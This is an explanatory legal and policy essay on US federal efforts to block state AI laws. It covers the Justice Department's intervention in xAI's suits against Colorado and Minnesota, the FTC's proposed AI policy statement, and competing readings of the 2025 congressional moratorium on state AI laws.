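The attorney general created the task force on 9 January 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). On 9 April Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's law, and on 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case. In its announcement, the department argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.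 It did not rely on the patchwork of state laws. Axios asked whether the case was connected to Commerce's review, but the department did not answer, according to *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

The exemption is probably the more awkward point for Colorado. Under its law, using AI to widen a pool of applicants or customers did not count as discrimination if the purpose was to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. If a company used race to do this, the state would have to explain why it allowed one racial preference and prohibited others. The department's attack on disparate impact is much broader, since it would also threaten older civil rights laws that have nothing to do with AI.

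No court decided either question. On the day the department stepped in, Colorado's attorney general joined xAI in asking for a temporary halt to enforcement, according to Proskauer's *Major developments put Colorado's AI law on ice ahead of implementation*. A federal magistrate judge ordered the halt on 27 April. Colorado legislators were already trying to amend the law, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement.

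Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law requires transparency, documentation and certain consumer rights when software materially influences an important decision. The law drops the old duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and should take effect on 1 January 2027. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* suggests that the change may leave xAI with little or nothing to sue about.

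This looks like a win for the administration, but it is hard to say how much the order contributed. Colorado had already postponed its law from February to June 2026. Governor Polis had also supported the moratorium in Congress, so he did not need much persuading. Still, within three weeks of the department's intervention, the state gave up the provision Trump had singled out, although no judge had found anything wrong with it.

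Minnesota has kept its law banning AI tools that create realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on free speech grounds on 27 July 2026, and the Justice Department filed in its support (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The judge also found that the balance of interests weighed "heavily in favor of the state" (Law360, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). xAI appealed the same day.

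That ruling is weak evidence about whether Colorado's original law would have survived, because the court based it largely on xAI's delay and the case concerned a very different kind of harm. But it shows that the department's support does not guarantee a win.

In November 2026 the Justice Department created another AI task force. Its job is to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

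### Is correcting bias deceptive?

Trump's instruction to the FTC rested on the theory that if a state forces a company to change a truthful output, the company deceives its customers by selling them the changed version. Frazier replied that many of the systems at issue make predictions about people, and a prediction is not true or false when the software makes it. If a score marks a tenant as likely to miss rent, nobody can confirm that until the tenant misses it.

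She also argued that Trump had misdescribed Colorado's law. The original law required companies to take reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination, disclose certain information, and let people appeal. It did not require anyone to alter an output. The FTC has long defined deception as a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. Frazier thought it made no sense to claim that limiting a score that rejects Black applicants more often than similar white ones would require misleading anybody.

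Her point about predictions is too strong. Nobody can check one tenant's score in advance, but a landlord can check a thousand scores afterwards. If the software gives 1,000 tenants a 20% chance of missing rent, about 200 should miss it. If a developer who wants equal approval rates cuts the score for Black applicants from 20% to 10%, although their actual rate is 20%, a landlord who relied on the new figure would expect 100 missed payments per thousand tenants and get 200. The landlord would have a fair complaint if the developer hadn't disclosed the change.

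This is the best case for the administration's theory, but Colorado's law did not require it. A developer could take reasonable care by removing a misleading input, such as eviction cases the tenant won. The landlord could also accept somewhat riskier tenants without changing anyone's score, because the cut-off is a business decision, not a statement of fact. A developer who did adjust the scores could avoid deceiving the landlord by disclosing the adjustment.

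David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defended the Colorado lawsuit by saying models should not have to "alter truthful output to comply with DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). That objection applies to the developer who secretly changed the 20% to 10%, but not to one who looks for a fairer score that predicts equally well.

The FTC released its proposal on 1 July 2026, more than three months late. It would treat a company as deceptive for steering an AI system toward undisclosed aims that users would not expect. The two commissioners who voted approved seeking public comment. Chairman Andrew Ferguson said a final policy would advance Trump's goal of American dominance in AI. Colorado had already repealed its law when the FTC said in its press release that the law appeared to "coerce" companies into altering outputs to suit the state's ideology, and that federal law preempts such a law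 where the two conflict.

Frazier responded for the Lawyers' Committee and eight other groups on 31 July. *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal, noting that it did not cite one consumer whom a company had deceived by complying with a state AI law. She also challenged the FTC's assumption that consumers overwhelmingly trust AI systems to serve their objectives, citing surveys that showed widespread distrust. Her most practical objection was that a company could no longer assume it was safe to obey state law. Because the proposal did not define "unexpected objective", a cautious company might cut back on complying with older civil rights laws too.

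The proposal met resistance from people with quite different politics. In a joint comment, State Attorneys General (2026) agreed with the FTC that consumers value accurate AI, but argued that removing unlawful bias is part of making it work properly. The International Center for Law & Economics, which analyses regulation through economics, said it knew of no state AI law that made it impossible to comply with the FTC Act as well. This matters because federal law usually displaces a state law by implication only when a company cannot obey both, or when the state law obstructs Congress's aims.

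Lawyers disagree about how much the proposal could achieve. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* warned that the proposal's preemption theory could substantially affect new state laws. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* found no meaningful argument for preemption in the proposal. The second view is more convincing on the law, since a policy statement only explains how an agency intends to use its powers and cannot displace a state law by itself. But Frazier's worry about cautious companies doesn't depend on the FTC being right, because a company might change its behaviour to avoid an investigation.

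The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026. The proposal would nearly reverse the agency's position in 2021, when it warned businesses that using a discriminatory algorithm could break federal law. Brody, then senior counsel at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, called that warning "a big and positive step forward" in the group's *FTC Declares Racially Biased Algorithms in Artificial Intelligence Unfair and Deceptive*. He does not seem to have commented publicly on any of Trump's orders.

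## Would the 2025 moratorium have blocked most state civil law involving computers?

Brody spoke out against the moratorium, which came before Congress more than six months before Trump's order against state AI laws. It was section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill that the House passed 215–214 on 22 May 2025, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The moratorium would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce.

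Five days after the vote, Brody (2025) argued in *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech* that the clause would stop states from enforcing almost any civil law when someone had used a computer. He had left the Digital Justice Initiative by then and was writing on his own behalf. He wasn't sure whether the House had intended this result or had just drafted the clause badly.

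### Brody's reading of the clause

The clause told states not to "enforce" certain laws, and Brody argued that this covered private lawsuits under those laws. A tenant who sues a landlord is not a state, but the state court that decides the case applies state law, so he reasoned that the state is enforcing it. He cited *New York Times v. Sullivan*, in which the Supreme Court applied the Constitution's free speech protections to a private defamation suit for the same reason. That case did not interpret the word "enforce" in a statute, so it doesn't settle the point. Cantwell, in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, also expected the clause to block private lawsuits, such as those by victims of sexually explicit deepfakes.

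Brody then argued that "otherwise regulating" covers every law, even one that doesn't mention AI, because all laws regulate. On his reading, a court that applied an ordinary anti-discrimination law to a tenant-screening score would be regulating the score.

Brody's best-known conclusion was that the bill's definition of an automated decision system amounted to "any meaningful use of a computer". The bill's definition took in software based on AI, data analytics, machine learning or statistical models, provided that it produced a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, that would "materially influence or replace human decision making". Brody said nearly everything a computer does involves analysing data, any output except raw binary code is simplified, and any useful output influences a decision. He had made almost the same complaint in 2024 about a privacy bill he was trying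 to improve rather than defeat.

The exceptions could have narrowed all this. The bill exempted state laws to the extent that breaking them carried a criminal penalty, so states could still have prosecuted hacking and stalking. For civil laws, it listed three conditions, joined by "and":

1. The law's primary purpose and effect is to help people deploy AI, or to streamline procedures such as permits in a way that does so.
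2. The law places no substantive requirement on AI, unless federal law imposes that requirement or a generally applicable law imposes it in the same way on comparable non-AI systems.
3. The law charges no fee or bond, unless the charge is reasonable and the same for comparable non-AI systems.

Brody's first objection was that a law had to meet all three conditions to be exempt. It would have to give AI special help and also treat AI like everything else, and hardly any law does both. His second objection was that the exception for generally applicable laws would fail even if the conditions weren't joined by "and". If any meaningful use of a computer counts as an automated decision system, a comparable system has to be one that works without a computer. He thought a ban on refusing customers because of their race might survive, since it covers physical shops too, but a ban on using software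 to raise rents unfairly might not.

### What he thought would fall

Brody listed 13 areas of law at risk. He put civil rights first because state laws often protect more people than federal ones do. He also warned that companies might be unable to rely on contracts for computer services, since contract law is almost entirely state law.

He said the moratorium would eliminate state privacy laws too, including the Illinois law on biometric data. Cantwell also opposed the moratorium, but thought most privacy laws would lose only their provisions on automated decisions. State lawmakers also disagreed with each other. Steve Elkins, who wrote Minnesota's privacy law, told IAPP that the law's rules on profiling would probably be blocked even though they never mention artificial intelligence. Collin Walke, who had led similar efforts in Oklahoma, did not expect the moratorium to affect existing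 privacy laws.

Brody even thought the clause would block state subsidies for AI. His own reading doesn't support so broad a claim. An unrestricted grant would help AI, place no requirement on it and charge no fee, so it would meet all three conditions. A grant that required documentation from the AI systems it funded might fail the second condition.

### One lawsuit, two readings

Suppose the rejected tenant sues the landlord under a state fair housing law that allows disparate impact claims. The screening software is an automated decision system because it produces a score to influence the landlord's decision. If the vendor sells it across the country, it is also in interstate commerce. On Brody's reading, the tenant's lawsuit would need an exception to proceed.

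The state fair housing law would meet the second condition, because it also applies to a landlord who scores paper applications by hand, and the third, because it charges no fee. But it would fail the first, because its main purpose is not to help AI. The tenant would therefore lose the state claim for ten years, though a claim under the federal Fair Housing Act would remain. In this case, Brody's argument depends on the word "and", which requires a law to meet every condition, rather than on his claim about computers in general.

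Frazier and Thierer (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, written for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. (This is Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, not Leah Frazier of the Lawyers' Committee.) They said the moratorium targeted laws that single out AI, and that general civil rights and consumer laws would still apply. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, also read it narrowly. On this view, the tenant could sue because the fair housing law treats the software and the paper scorecard alike. But Frazier and Thierer presented the three conditions as separate exceptions, any one of which could save a law, and did not explain how that reading fits the word "and".

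Even under the narrow reading, the moratorium would have blocked a state law requiring developers to test screening software for bias, because such a law applies only to that software. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, rated Colorado's original AI law as likely to be blocked, according to Tech Policy Press. The tenant could still have sued, but without the required tests, which might have supplied the evidence.

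Frazier and Thierer suggested that states could avoid the problem by strengthening anti-discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems" used in lending. But the moratorium covered automated decision systems by name, so it would probably have blocked that law too. Brody was right that the definition could cover laws their drafters thought were neutral.

### How a court might have decided

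Courts usually use the surrounding words to work out what a broad term in a statute means, whereas Brody read the moratorium one phrase at a time. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court decided that a fish was not a "tangible object" under a law against destroying records and documents, even though one can touch a fish. A score, a classification and a recommendation are all judgments that help someone decide something, so a court could easily limit "simplified output" to results of that kind. That reading would still cover a spreadsheet that ranks tenants, but probably not a server that merely delivers a web page.

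Courts also want clear language before they conclude that Congress has displaced traditional state powers. In *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991), Missouri judges argued that the state's mandatory retirement age violated the federal law against age discrimination. The Supreme Court ruled against them because Congress had not made clear that the law covered state judges.

*Bond v. United States* (2014) is closer to Brody's problem. Bond had spread toxic chemicals on a rival's car, mailbox and door, causing a minor burn, and federal prosecutors charged her under a law against chemical weapons. The law's definition literally covered the chemicals, but the Court refused to apply it because it doubted that Congress had meant to turn a local assault into a chemical weapons crime. A judge might likewise doubt that Congress had meant to suspend much of state contract law in a clause about AI.

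Precedent also counts against Brody on contracts and negligence, which are mostly common law, or law that judges develop through their decisions. He said "law or regulation" means "law", since regulations are laws. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that similar words in a boat safety statute did not cover common-law claims, partly because such a broad reading of "law" would make the word "regulation" unnecessary. Brody could reply that the moratorium listed civil liability among the requirements that states could not place on AI.

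The "and" is harder to explain away. A literal reading would make the exception for generally applicable laws nearly useless, a result courts try to avoid. But Brody pointed out that replacing "and" with "or" would exempt every law that charged no special fee and leave almost nothing of the moratorium. A judge could instead treat the first two conditions as alternatives and apply the third to both, which would make sense of the clause but require reorganising the text the House had passed.

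Some judges would refuse to do that. The moratorium would have expressly displaced state law, and in 2016 the Supreme Court said it would not presume against preemption when a statute expressly preempts state law. Frazier and Thierer acknowledged that lawyers debate whether the presumption applies in such cases.

So the moratorium probably would not have blocked most state civil law involving computers. Brody's prediction of five to ten years of litigation is more plausible. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, found little agreement on what "generally applicable" means. For example, Tennessee's ELVIS Act bans unauthorised copying of an artist's voice by any technology, but legislators passed it because of AI, so it is unclear whether a court would consider it generally applicable.

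### The case for one national rule

Supporters wanted to spare companies from following many different state AI laws. Frazier and Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states. They said proposals in New York and Illinois alone would subject developers to separate reporting rules and regular outside audits, which small companies would be least able to afford.

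The number of bills overstates the burden, since many never become law. But one large state can still burden everyone. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025) describes the complaint that California's market is big enough to make its rules effectively national, although people in other states can't vote on them.

Frazier and Thierer also answered the objection that Congress would be removing state rules without replacing them. They cited a 1998 law in which Congress restricted state taxes on internet access without creating a federal tax instead. That is a fair precedent, though much narrower than the moratorium. Their examples of airlines and medicines are less helpful, because federal agencies regulate safety in both industries.

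OpenAI lawyer Ben Rossen said at an IAPP event that differing state privacy laws had become "manageable", but that a patchwork of rules for frontier AI, the most advanced models, would be "really damaging". This is a good argument for national rules on how companies build such models. It is a much weaker argument for blocking state laws on tenant screening, because landlords already follow housing laws that vary by state.

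### What the Senate changed

The Senate's Byrd rule bars measures that are mostly non-budgetary from budget bills that can pass by a simple majority, so Senate Republicans made the ban a condition of federal broadband money. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reported that the Senate's rules adviser approved this if it applied only to $500 million in new funds. Critics had feared that states could lose access to the whole $42 billion programme.

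On 29 June, Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed on another version, which cut the moratorium from ten years to five. In *The AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) analysed the changes. The Senate Commerce Committee quoted the new exemption in *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*.

| Brody's objection | The version of 29 June |
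|---|---|
| A civil law had to meet all three conditions | Apparently fixed: helping AI and being generally applicable became alternatives |
| A general law needed a non-computer equivalent | Replaced by a test of "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI |
| Contract and negligence law were at risk | Common law exempt, subject to the burden test |
| "Automated decision system" was too broad | Category kept |
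| States lost control of their own laws | States could refuse by giving up federal money, though Cantwell doubted they would have a real choice |

The tenant's claim would have been safer, but still open to challenge. The exemption named consumer protection, child safety and some other laws, but not civil rights laws. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* treated civil rights laws as generally applicable anyway, which is reasonable because the list was only illustrative. But a software vendor could still argue that disparate impact law burdens AI disproportionately, because a score leaves a record that a plaintiff can analyse and a landlord's hunches usually don't. The argument might well lose, but the tenant would have to pay a lawyer to answer it.

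Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. According to Axios (2025), she said the deal could let technology companies continue to "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal protections for children and privacy.

Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment from Blackburn, Cantwell and Susan Collins to remove the moratorium, as EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) recorded. Trump signed the rest of the bill on 4 July.

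The vote doesn't show that senators accepted Brody's reading. Even Cruz voted to remove the clause once the deal had collapsed. Seventeen Republican governors and a coalition of 40 state attorneys general had opposed the clause, but a politician could object to losing power over AI without believing that contract law was in danger.

### Later attempts in Congress

In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, according to the Center for American Progress's *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. Congress passed the bill without it. Biometric Update reported that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". That phrase revived the vague wording of the Blackburn-Cruz deal.

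Other proposals were narrower. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the draft targeted laws on developing AI models, such as California's requirement to publish summaries of training data.

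In July the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues. It would let the Commerce Department suspend a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also preempt new state requirements for developers on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but preserve state consumer protection, according to BillTrack50. The bill appears to leave the tenant's suit against the landlord intact. A state requirement that developers audit screening software could be blocked only if the preemption extended beyond frontier models and covered bias audits.

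Senate negotiators were working on another draft in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that it would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Congress does not appear to have passed any of these proposals by early December 2026.

### Does Brody oppose preemption itself?

Brody accepts some federal preemption of state law. He supports the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have displaced some state privacy laws, and in 2024 he was open to a federal ceiling as strong as the laws it displaced. His essay on the moratorium sometimes reads like a defence of state power in general. He wrote that the clause would "decimate federalism" and stop states from serving as laboratories of democracy.

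These positions are consistent if his main concern is whether people keep their protections. The moratorium would have removed state protections without adding federal ones, while the privacy bill offered new rights in exchange. Blackburn set a similar condition when she abandoned the compromise, though she had different protections in mind.

Still, Brody's point about states as laboratories also applies to laws he likes. A strong federal ceiling could weaken as technology changes, and states would then have to wait for Congress to fix it. His condition would need to hold for as long as the ceiling lasts, not just when Congress passes it.

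### Using AI while Congress is stuck

In *AI is McDonald's* (23 February 2026), Brody compared AI to fast food. McDonald's made eating out cheap enough for ordinary families, but the food was unhealthy and the company exploited low-paid workers. He thought AI could similarly give more people access to custom software and design work, but with lower quality and harms that fall heavily on poor communities and communities of color.

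He called for a "both, and" strategy. He wanted Congress to pass the AI Civil Rights Act, the 2022 privacy bill and the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, a bill on government surveillance. But he wrote that even if major reforms remained out of reach, using AI to reduce harm would still be "a net positive interim step". He suggested that advocates could use it to investigate hate crimes that police ignore, register voters or help public defenders with huge caseloads. He also asked what a housing or hiring algorithm would look like if its designers set out to increase equal opportunity.

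Brody offered these mostly as questions and gave no evidence that the tools would work. He said imperfect AI is often good enough when the stakes are low or the alternative is nothing. That easily covers a nonprofit that needs a decent flyer, but not a public defender's client, who could go to prison if the software overlooks a witness and who would otherwise still have a lawyer, though an overworked one.
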